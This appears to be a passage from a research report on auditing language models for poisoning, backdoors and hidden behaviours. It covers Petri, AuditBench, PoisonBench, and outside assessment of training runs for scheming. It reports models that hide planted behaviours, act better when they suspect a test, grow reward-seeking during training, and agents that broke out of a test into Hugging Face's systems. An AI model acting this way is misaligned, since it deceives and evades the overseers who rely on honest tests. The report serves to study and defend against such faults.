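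All of this assumes that the base model is clean. If the vendor started from a poisoned base, both models would share the behaviour, and comparing them would probably not reveal it. A buyer also may not know which base the vendor used. Haselhorst and colleagues deal with this second problem by training a public model, which they assume is clean, to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. Prompts on which the two models still differ sharply are worth inspecting.

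In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. On triggering prompts, it differed from the copy by about 204 times the normal variation, compared with about 4 times on near misses. The method gives the auditor a ranked list of prompts to investigate. However, the researchers included a few topics close to the triggers in their test prompts, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. An auditor whose collection lacked such topics would have a harder time.

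### How Petri runs an audit

Auditors usually begin an alignment audit by talking to the model. The best-known automated tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and later handed to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that no AI laboratory would control it. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and Britain's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

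Petri uses three models. The *target* is the model under test. The *auditor* plays the user, invents the results of any software tools the target calls, and steers the conversation. The *judge* reads the transcript afterwards. A person starts the process with a seed, a short description of the scenario. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor plays someone who doesn't realise they are near the start of a manic episode, and tries to get the target to support irrational or destructive plans. If the target refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try a different approach.

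The judge reads every branch, including the ones the auditor abandoned, and scores the target from 1 to 10 on qualities such as deception and flattery. It must justify each score and cite the relevant parts of the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises users to look first at the scores for the audit itself, because an auditor that failed to set up a coherent scenario has not tested the target.

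In the full comparison in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 seeds on every target, and three judges scored the resulting 362 conversations for each target. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because a target's average depends on how many of the seeds could bring out the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. A low deception score therefore means that the model deceived less than others in these scenarios, but it doesn't estimate how often the model will deceive real users.

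The larger problem with Petri is that models often notice they are being tested and behave better. Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. These changes roughly halved how often Claude models said they were being tested. They may also have reduced unspoken suspicion, but Anthropic has no firm evidence of that. Some of the new scenarios were so subtle that models missed the opportunity to misbehave.

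Petri's conversations are still fairly easy to tell from real ones. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) compared Petri's coding audits with real use. The audits had a "realism win rate" of 4.6%, which rose to 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The rate at which models cheated on the tasks did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about older audits, at least for cheating on code. An add-on called Dish goes further by running the target inside the software that surrounds it in real use.

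None of this helps much with a backdoor, because nobody is likely to have written a seed that contains the trigger.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Testing an audit tool requires some models whose faults are already known. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models with known hidden behaviours, based on Llama 3.3 70B. The 14 behaviours include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. One model inserts hidden messages about AI welfare into its output, but only when it appears to be writing training data for another model.

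The team gave each behaviour to four models, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to reveal it. Half the models trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half trained on 40,000 documents, such as fictional test reports, that described a model with the behaviour. Many models then disclosed the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The team therefore trained half of each group on good evasive answers, and the other half on evasive answers marked as good alongside disclosures marked as bad. The second method made the models more secretive.

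An investigator agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model normally, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. The team ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Extra tool | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
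| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the target's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools are all black-box, and they take the model out of its usual role as an assistant, where it has learned to be evasive. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When the model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this method, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on the less secretive versions of the model.

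The helper model matters because it writes many varied prompts for a given technique and returns all the results together. Without the helper, the investigator used the same techniques poorly, and never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the audits where it was available.

White-box tools sometimes found evidence that the investigator failed to use. One of them breaks a model's internal activity into labelled features. On a model that cheated at impossible coding problems, it displayed features about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Altering a model's activity to encourage honesty was counterproductive, because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. This investigator did better with black-box tools, but a more capable one might get more out of internal evidence. However, Sun and colleagues' results agree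 with those of *AuditBench*. Comparing predictions worked much better for locating the poisoned task than comparing the two models' internal activity.

The way the team planted the behaviour mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in an average of 51.3% of audits on the less secretive models trained on documents, but only 22.2% on the more secretive models trained on demonstrations. Using raw text completion with a helper, the investigator found over 80% of the behaviours planted through documents, probably because this tool prompts the model in the same format as its training data. For the more secretive models trained on demonstrations, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

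This difference is worrying for buyers of fine-tuned models, because the post-training data that vendors sell consists largely of demonstrations. It may be more reassuring about behaviour that a model picks up from web pages about AI, but fine-tuning a finished assistant on 40,000 documents is a poor imitation of pretraining, so the result may not hold there.

Auditing is even harder when a model's covert loyalty appears only under a very narrow condition. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that black-box audits mostly missed such loyalties unless the auditor already knew whom the model favoured. They also report that monitoring the training data did find poisoned examples.

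### False alarms and clean controls

Every *AuditBench* model had a planted behaviour for the investigator to identify. The success rates therefore don't show how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a clean model. The investigator would presumably report something, because it had ten guesses to fill.

As with filters that search for rare poisoned pages, false alarms can outnumber real finds when few models are bad. If, say, 100 of the 100,000 models on a sharing site had backdoors, a scanner that caught 88% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would flag 88 bad models and 999 good ones. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of its 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of passing that test, because

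$$0.9^{13} \approx 0.25$$

The clean models also have to be trained in a similar way to the suspect. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that searches the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. It produced no false alarms until the researchers tried six clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, two of which it flagged. Rescaling the measurements removed both false alarms without losing any detections of backdoored models in that test. But a buyer usually doesn't know the seller's learning rate, and other differences in training might cause false alarms that nobody has looked for. For one family of models, the researchers based the detector's threshold on a single clean example.

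*Localize-and-Detect* was tested more thoroughly, on 30 clean models in its main set and 48 more that the team had fine-tuned, each on a different task. It wrongly flagged one of the 30 and one or two of the 48, depending on the run. The false alarms were easy to understand. In one model, fine-tuning had caused the phrase "make sure" to recur in summaries of dialogue.

A person can dismiss that alarm in seconds, a considerable advantage over a tool that gives only a suspicion score. A scanner that recovers a trigger is better still, because anyone can type it in and see what happens. Tools like these can raise more false alarms and still be useful, since each one is quick to check. An investigator's report that a model seems subtly loyal to a foreign government is much harder to confirm or rule out. The obvious check is to run the same audit on a clean model from the same base, but many buyers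 won't have one.

### Planted behaviours and real ones

The detection rates in this research come almost entirely from behaviours that researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that this makes their models too easy to audit. Narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a behaviour that developed gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely. Microsoft's scanner may have had a similar advantage, because the team trained its test models on poisoned data until the backdoor was well established. A model with a weaker backdoor might not leak the trigger.

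In other ways the planted behaviours may be harder to detect than real ones. The *AuditBench* models were trained not to reveal them. A model that picked up a political slant from web pages would not have had that training and might show the slant when asked about politics.

Haselhorst and colleagues offer a little evidence from behaviour that no researcher planted. They tested whether their method could find censorship of sensitive political topics in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, using 518 groups of prompts, two of which were relevant. The method scored 0.54 with one measure of distance and 0.30 with another, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.16. So it does find something real, but this is a weak test of how it would do on an unknown fault, because only two groups were relevant and people already knew to look for the censorship.

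Sheshadri and colleagues admit that nobody knows which of their training methods best imitates the problems of future models, and they recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways. Until someone collects real cases, the published rates are more useful for choosing between tools than for estimating the chance that an audit would catch a real attack.

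## The view that the training process must be assessed

Audits and scanners examine a model after training has ended, when some of the evidence may be gone. Training may have taught the model to hide a fault, or the developer may have noticed the fault and trained the model until it no longer showed. A clean result for this year's model is also weak evidence that 100 bad examples would not corrupt next year's, which the developer will probably train using similar vendors, filters and settings.

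Some researchers therefore want to assess the training process. A developer can do part of this alone by attacking a copy of its own process. Letting outsiders examine a real training run is more contentious because it exposes the developer's most valuable secrets.

### Poisoning a copy on purpose

A *susceptibility test* adds known poison to a trial run. To learn whether a vendor could plant the marmalade habit, a developer might fine-tune copies of one checkpoint on data containing 50, 100 or 200 marmalade examples. The developer would also fine-tune a copy without the poison, because an ordinary model sometimes mentions marmalade too.

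Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, turned this idea into a benchmark for preference data. They scored each attack with two formulas:

$$\text{success} = f_{\text{trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{stealth} = 1 - |f_{\text{no trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}|$$

Here *f* is how often a model mentions the planted subject. The first formula compares the poisoned model's answers with a clean model's on prompts that contain the trigger, and the second does the same for prompts without it. If a clean model mentions marmalade in 2% of its answers, and the poisoned model mentions it in 62% with the trigger and 3% without, success is 60 points and stealth is 99%.

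The benchmark has two tasks. In content injection, the attacker poisons 3% of HH-RLHF to make the model mention a company or a political subject. In alignment deterioration, the attacker poisons 5% (about 3,100 pairs) of another public dataset, UltraFeedback, to make the model less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions. Fu and colleagues ran both tasks on 21 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using DPO for the preference training.

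Susceptibility varied widely between models. Content injection averaged 82 points over four planted subjects on Qwen-1.5-14B and less than 1 on Yi-1.5-9B. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average rose unevenly from 8 points for the smallest model to 78 for the largest. The attack was slightly less effective on the larger Yi model than on the smaller one, but it barely worked on either, so the difference means little. In the other task, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on an automatic grader's scale, while honesty never fell by more than 12.

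The choice of trigger mattered as much as the choice of model. With Llama-3-8B and one planted brand name, success ranged from 5 to 97 points across eight triggers. A developer who tested only a weak trigger would have concluded that its training process was robust.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share and fitted a line to the logarithm of *f*, from which they concluded that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. Their own numbers don't support this well. For Qwen-1.5-14B and the same brand name, the fitted line is

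$$\ln f = 154r - 7.36$$

where *r* is the poisoned share and the logarithm is presumably natural. This gives a frequency of 0.06% with no poison and only 0.3% when 1% of the data is poisoned. At 3% it gives about 6%, although the main experiment measured about 65%. A developer should therefore test the amounts of poison it is worried about and not rely on a curve fitted to other amounts.

PoisonBench is now mainly of historical interest. The models it tested date from 2024 or earlier, and it poisoned a single stage of training, with no later training that might have removed the backdoor. The later experiments on dilution and post-training are a better template for a developer's own tests, though they cost more because runs must be repeated to allow for chance.

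The benchmark did show that developers can use such a test to compare training recipes before anyone attacks. Fu and colleagues tried five preference-training algorithms on one Llama model. The average loss of helpfulness and harmlessness was 23 points with the most resistant algorithm and 30 with DPO. With an algorithm designed to cope with mislabelled data, the loss was 29 points, so that design gave almost no protection against deliberate poisoning.

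A developer that tests its training process on poisoned data learns only about the attacks it thought to try. Testing fine-tuning is much cheaper than testing pretraining, where a full-sized poisoned copy would cost about as much as the real model. To test pretraining, the developer would have to use small copies and hope that the large model behaves similarly.

### What a training run might reveal

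Susceptibility tests don't show what happened in the training run that produced the real model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is the fullest proposal for finding that out. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard.

Its argument concerns *scheming*, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them. According to Apollo, a scheming model escapes detection only if it meets two conditions. It must do nothing plainly bad while its developers have effective oversight, and its reasoning must be too obscure for anyone to work out what it would do in other circumstances.

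A model partway through training may not yet meet both conditions. It might write down a plan that it later learns to leave unwritten, or that further training hides. Apollo is "very uncertain" how often scheming would be easier to detect during training, and accepts that it might be undetectable throughout. It argues that a plausible chance of easier detection justifies looking.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo and OpenAI from the same month, gives this some support. The researchers took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and left out safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse.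 Both copies then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping a promise.

An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the model's honesty came to depend heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. An ordinary test could easily miss this, because a model that expects the grader to reward honesty will be honest.

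The study shows that a bad tendency can grow during a training run and that someone with the checkpoints can measure it. The run left out the safety training that might have hidden the tendency, so the study doesn't show that the tendency later becomes hard to see. OpenAI's own researchers took part, so the assessment wasn't independent.

Some faults in training leave a clear record even if nobody can see them in the finished model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes several that Anthropic has disclosed. In one, a technical error made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. This could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader, making it less useful for catching misbehaviour. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its screening missed some problematic environments before a model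 trained on them.

### Checkpoints, data and decisions

Apollo divides training-run assessments by what the outsiders examine:

| Assessment | Material examined | What it could show | Suggested pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluation | Copies of the model from different points in post-training | When a tendency rises or falls | The developer runs the outsiders' tests and returns the transcripts |
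| Data inspection | Fine-tuning data, environments, reward models and the model's attempts at tasks | Whether training rewarded the behaviour, and where it came from | The outsiders study an old run, or the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently |
| Process review | A log of what the developer changed during the run, and why | Whether repeated repairs have hidden the warning signs | The developer shares a log with some details removed |

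Checkpoint evaluations are the easiest to arrange, and Apollo wants developers to start them immediately. Outsiders would learn more if they could query the checkpoints directly and follow up on odd answers. In both cases, the results depend on the tests. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe an Anthropic checkpoint that showed a strong tendency to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face, although Anthropic's automated alignment tests had found no severe misalignment in it.

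A checkpoint evaluation also can't establish what happened in training. If a checkpoint pretends to share its developer's aims during a test, it matters a great deal whether it did the same on real training tasks and was rewarded for it. Only the training records can show that. They may also show whether the behaviour came from one broken dataset or from weak pressure spread over hundreds of environments. Apollo expects developers' own teams to be under pressure to conclude that the problem is easy to diagnose and fix.

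Apollo suggests that outsiders who aren't allowed to see a developer's data could send the developer instructions for a language-model grader. The developer would run the grader on the data and return the scores, perhaps with the highest-scoring examples. This would protect the data, although the outsiders would probably need to see some of it to write good instructions.

Process reviews address a problem that reviewers could miss even with complete access to the data. When a developer sees a bad sign during training, it may repair a grader and go back to an earlier checkpoint, or add examples of better behaviour. Each repair may be sensible, but a developer who keeps adjusting the run until the warning signs stop has selected for a model without warning signs, and that model may still have the fault. *Alignment Forecasting* raised a similar worry about repeated safety training. Nobody knows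 how much adjustment is too much, and Apollo admits that a log would be easier to obtain than to interpret.

### How far the argument applies to bad data

Apollo sets aside other uses of these assessments. Its proposal covers only post-training, which excludes poisoned web pages in a pretraining corpus. Charnock, Williams and colleagues, however, list checking the integrity of training data as another use for outside assessors working inside a company. The three kinds of assessment would not be equally useful for this purpose.

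Checkpoint evaluations would do little to detect a backdoor. They might catch a scheming model before it learns to be careful, but a backdoor stays hidden throughout training unless someone supplies the trigger. The agents with poisoned pretraining even became more responsive to the file-path trigger during clean fine-tuning. Only an evaluator who already knew the trigger could have tracked this change across checkpoints.

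Checkpoints are much more useful for a habit without a trigger, because they can date it. Suppose a developer has saved 64 checkpoints at equal intervals during fine-tuning, and the finished model puts marmalade in every poem. If the habit appeared once and stayed, testing the middle checkpoint shows which half of the run to search. Repeating this finds the right interval in

$$\log_2 64 = 6$$

tests. For a dataset the size of Olmo 3's 2.27 million fine-tuning prompts, used once, that leaves about 35,000 to inspect. The search could go wrong if the habit came and went, as some backdoors did in the replication of *Sleeper Agents*. Saved checkpoints also give an auditor the correct earlier model to compare with the finished one, which the buyer of a finished model often lacks.

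Data inspection applies most directly, and it did find poisoned examples in Lamerton and Roger's study of secret loyalties. But developers are most likely to permit inspection of a small sample, which is better at catching widespread faults than deliberate poison. If 1% of 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts are faulty, a random sample of 300 will contain at least one of them about 95% of the time. If an attacker has altered ten prompts, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 3%, and the inspector would still have to recognise what was wrong. An inspector looking for poison would do better to choose the sample by supplier, or by a sudden change in the model's behaviour.

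A process review could help after an incomplete repair, such as the pirate training that only suppressed a backdoor in the *Sleeper Agents* replication. An auditor who received only the pirate-speaking model might have passed it. An auditor who also had a log showing that the developer had seen the planted sentence and trained against it would know exactly what to look for.

### Secrets, methods, incentives and cost

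Developers will probably object mainly that training data and methods are trade secrets. Apollo replies that some secrets are valuable only in bulk. An outsider who reads training data on the developer's own machines, with strict limits on what can leave them, can't take enough to help a competitor. Other secrets, such as a detail of the model's architecture, are short enough to remember, so network controls can't protect them. For those, Apollo relies on confidentiality agreements.

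Charnock, Williams and colleagues would also make assessors wait before joining a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With strong enough restrictions, an assessor might be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to leave for a competitor immediately.

The methods are also immature. Outsiders can't develop good ways to study training runs without seeing some, and developers have little reason to open their runs to people without proven methods. Apollo intends the pilots on old runs and narrow slices of data to address this problem. They seem worth trying, but an old run may not contain the faults of a new one.

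Incentives are harder to fix. Developers have commercial reasons to correct faults that annoy customers, but much weaker reasons to search for faults nobody can see. Supporters could argue that assessments would pay for themselves by catching broken reward models early. Apollo doubts this, because developers already look for such problems and know their own systems better. The commercial case may be stronger for purchased data, since a developer would presumably want to know if a vendor had sold it poisoned data.

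Developers may also fear what assessors will find and who else will learn of it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite a case in which an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. They think agreed rules for redaction and publication can reduce such risks, but concede that developers will have to accept much of the exposure because assessments are meant to find faults.

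Apollo is optimistic about the cost of such assessments because outsiders can study a training run while it is still going on, whereas tests of a finished model can delay its release. The work may still be expensive. In the summer of 2026, two outside groups investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Their on-site work was planned for two days but took six, and the AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. A full training run would produce far more material.

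### What outsiders have been able to see

At the start of 2026, outside evaluators had far less access than Apollo wants. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators often had only black-box access, limited information that they couldn't always verify, and days rather than weeks to work. Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to training data, source code and internal test results as "currently highly limited".

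Access then improved quickly through *embedded assessments*, in which outsiders work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, conducted the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. METR and Redwood Research then carried out the six-day investigation at OpenAI, but could not query the model involved. Both projects concerned the behaviour and monitoring of agents, so neither assessed a training run.

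In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders employee-like access. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic considers training information too commercially sensitive to publish, and wants evaluators to examine it privately and report their conclusions. Apollo makes the same argument for using outsiders, since a developer can't otherwise give the public good reason to believe what it says about its own training.

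OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo, the research group Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests for post-training. Apollo's project is the closest to an assessment of a training run. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, and one of their four questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the company's controls.

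Critics soon pointed out the programme's limits. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that it appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo without a definite answer. However, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of the eventual report should be able to judge how far to trust a reassuring result.

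Apollo's four-month pilot runs into 2027, and no outside group appears to have published a full assessment of a frontier training run yet. Even a successful pilot would leave the risk of bad data largely unexamined, because all four of its questions concern subversion by the model rather than tampering by a supplier.

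## What an adequate robustness assessment would have to test

A good assessment of alignment robustness would draw on suppliers' records, datasets, training runs and finished models, because each can reveal faults that the others miss. The Coalition for Secure AI asks for similarly broad risk assessment, covering the whole pipeline from acquiring data to deploying the model. Reese and colleagues also want ways to notice when someone has taken over a source that developers trust. GCSCC (2026), a report from a cyber-security centre at Oxford, describes growing recognition that the AI supply chain needs attention alongside alignment.

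### How experts rank the need

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated the areas they knew from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance was whether solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability was whether another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gave each area a "promise" score out of 25, and 76 areas had enough ratings to be ranked.

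| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 14 |
| Defending against poisoning and backdoors | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 36 |
| Auditing and filtering training data | 4.00 | 3.50 | 14.00 | 38 |
| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 | 41 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 12.00 | 52 |

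Supply-chain integrity came joint seventh for importance but only 41st overall, because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. The survey report suggests that it needs a larger programme lasting several years. Respondents were much more hopeful about evaluation in general.

These rankings are fragile, since only four to seven people rated each area concerning poisoning or the supply chain. If one of the four people who rated poisoning defences had given one more point on each scale, the area would have risen from 36th place to tied for 19th. The survey also closed seven months before Souly and colleagues published their experiments, whose results might have changed some answers.

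Respondents to the survey thought that testers could probably find hidden abilities they already suspected, but that unexpected ones would be much harder to find. This concern applies directly to backdoors.

### Nine requirements

According to CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a paper from an American national security think tank, the 2026 defence authorisation law requires the Department of Defense to develop standardised frameworks for assessing AI models. The same law requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before they buy them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) is more specific, recommending traceable data, safety tests that include trigger-like contexts, and comparisons between fine-tuned models and their base models.

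The requirements below come from the experimental evidence and not from an official standard.

| What to test | Finding that motivates it | Current tools | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of each dataset | A hundred poisoned examples compromised Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agent | Signatures, processing records and bills of materials | Data can be bad before anyone signs it, and most web pages have no accountable signer |
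| Known poison, varied by number, share, stage and kind | Number mattered most for Souly and colleagues' backdoors, and share for Draganov and colleagues' covert preference | Trial runs with planted poison, as in *PoisonBench* | Nobody has published such a test at frontier scale |
| Rare, ordinary and topic-based conditions | Hu and colleagues' largest models ran the planted command on 51% of single tries with ordinary file paths and 2% with a rare string | Microsoft's scanner for fixed strings, and *Localize-and-Detect* for habits tied to a task | Triggers that depend on a situation, and tasks missing from the auditor's list |
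| Actions as well as text | Pallakonda and colleagues trained an agent to upload credentials while doing its normal work | Agent tests in realistic software, such as Petri with Dish | The tester still has to supply the trigger |
| Persistence under further training | Clean fine-tuning raised the success rate of Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor from 30% to 92% | Repeated tests on successive checkpoints | The tests follow only behaviour the tester already knows how to elicit |
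| Unplanned generalisation | Training on insecure code made GPT-4o give misaligned answers to 20% of Betley and colleagues' selected questions | Chen and colleagues' forecaster, and broad audits | Forecasts contain many errors, and small trial models may not show the effect |
| Clean controls and false-alarm rates | Without a base model for comparison, Sun and colleagues' search flagged 28 of 30 clean models | Clean models with matching training | Buyers rarely have any |
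| Auditors' success on models with known faults | The best tool in *AuditBench* succeeded in 58% of audits | *AuditBench* | Planted faults may differ from real ones, and the set has no clean models |
| Behaviour of models that recognise a test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 often showed signs of suspecting a test | Petri's realism checks, and real system prompts and code | A model may suspect a test without saying so |

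A developer could attempt all nine. The buyer of a finished model can't repeat its training or inspect its data, so the developer would have to share those results or let an outsider check them.

An ordinary malware scan meets none of these requirements. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a model can be backdoored without containing any malicious code. A scan is still worth running, because an attacker can also hide malicious code in a model's files.

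### Designing the poisoned trial runs

The second requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because adding poison to a dataset of fixed size raises both the number of poisoned examples and their share. Four training runs can separate them:

| | About 25,000 examples in all | About 50,000 examples in all |
|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned examples | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
| 500 poisoned examples | 2% poisoned | 1% poisoned |

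If attack success depends on the number of poisoned examples, the two runs in each row should have similar success rates. If it depends on the poisoned share of the training data, the two runs with 1% poison should match. An assessor needs to know which it is to predict how the success rate will change when the developer collects more data.

Each combination also needs to be repeated, because chance can make a large difference near the threshold. Five repeats of each combination would take 20 runs for one planted behaviour at one stage of training. Testing three kinds of trigger at three stages would take 180 runs, slightly more than the 161 models that Pallakonda and colleagues trained. That many runs is practical only for small models.

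Since assessors can't test everything, they could reasonably start with purchased fine-tuning data, where the experiments required the fewest poisoned examples. They should measure the result after all later training, because post-training removes some backdoors and strengthens others. They should also poison two stages together in at least a few runs, since Sanderson and colleagues found that this can work when poisoning either stage alone does not.

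### Sabotage and accident

CNAS points out that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one, and many of the same detection and repair methods apply to both. Paying for two entirely separate assessments therefore makes little sense.

CNAS warns that misalignment may get worse as a model becomes more capable. Its example is a targeting system that has learned to aim at the wrong things and gets better at hitting them as its skill improves. An assessor should therefore repeat the alignment tests after an upgrade, even if the new training data is clean.

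A misaligned model can also become a malicious supplier. Developers increasingly use models to write training data, design rewards and evaluate the next model. CNAS warns that a misaligned model in these jobs could produce data that reinforces its own tendencies, plant backdoors, or overlook faults in its successor. A company that vets only its human vendors would miss these problems.

Both kinds of search are less reliable when models recognise tests. On some of Anthropic's misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test over 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test has something close to a backdoor, triggered by the absence of a test. An assessor with white-box access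 could run the same scenarios with and without the suppression and report both results. The comparison is imperfect because altering internal activity may have other effects, as the false confessions in *AuditBench* showed.

Some models reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning, so that reasoning is useful evidence. But CNAS warns that if government buyers penalise any model whose reasoning looks bad, developers may train the reasoning to look better without fixing the fault. That risk is another reason to include a process review.

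### How much testing is enough

Suppose a model shows some unwanted behaviour in a share *p* of prompts. The probability that *n* independent, randomly chosen prompts all fail to bring it out is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 1 in 100,000, this probability falls to 5% when

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.00001)} \approx 299{,}572$$

An assessor who tries about 300,000 prompts and never sees the behaviour can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 prompts of that kind. For any small rate *p*, the number of prompts needed for the same confidence is about 3 divided by *p*.

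Even then, a service that handles 10 million prompts a day could produce the behaviour up to 100 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the assessor recognises every instance. If an automatic judge catches only 80% of them, the test needs about 375,000 prompts. Hu and colleagues' results showed that repeating a few prompts many times is no substitute for trying new ones.

A bigger problem is that the result applies only to the kind of prompt the assessor sampled. Suppose the prankster's backdoor makes the model recommend marmalade whenever a user asks about lighthouses, which one user in a million does. A single question about lighthouses would expose the backdoor, but a random sample of 300,000 users' prompts has about a 74% chance of containing none. If the assessor instead draws the prompts from a collection of questions about tax law, even 300 million of them may not reveal the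 backdoor.

Dividing the same effort among many topics is often better. With 300 prompts on each of 1,000 topics, an assessor has about a 95% chance of seeing any behaviour that appears in at least 1% of prompts on one of those topics. This is a much weaker limit on the rate, but a working backdoor usually succeeds often once its trigger appears. The method still fails if the trigger's topic is missing from the list or the trigger is a nonsense string.

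Forecasting could reduce the number of trials. The expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues cites an Anthropic method for forecasting model failures at the scale of real use. But such a forecast would presumably also miss the triggered behavior unless the test prompts included something close to the trigger.

### A guarantee by vote

Another approach is to train in a way that makes a small amount of poison provably harmless. A developer splits the fine-tuning data into 20 parts, trains a separate copy of the model on each, and has the copies vote on every word of the answer. Suppose 14 copies vote for "harbour" and 6 for "coast". Each poisoned example is in only one part, so three of them can affect at most three copies. Even if each example gave the attacker complete control of a copy, "harbour" would still win by at least 11 votes to 9, though a fourth example could produce a tie.

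In general, *k* poisoned examples can't change the winner if

$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k+1$$

where *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub> are the votes for the first and second choices. The factor of two is there because each captured vote can both leave the winner and go to its rival. In the example, the lead is 8, which is enough for *k* = 3 but not for *k* = 4.

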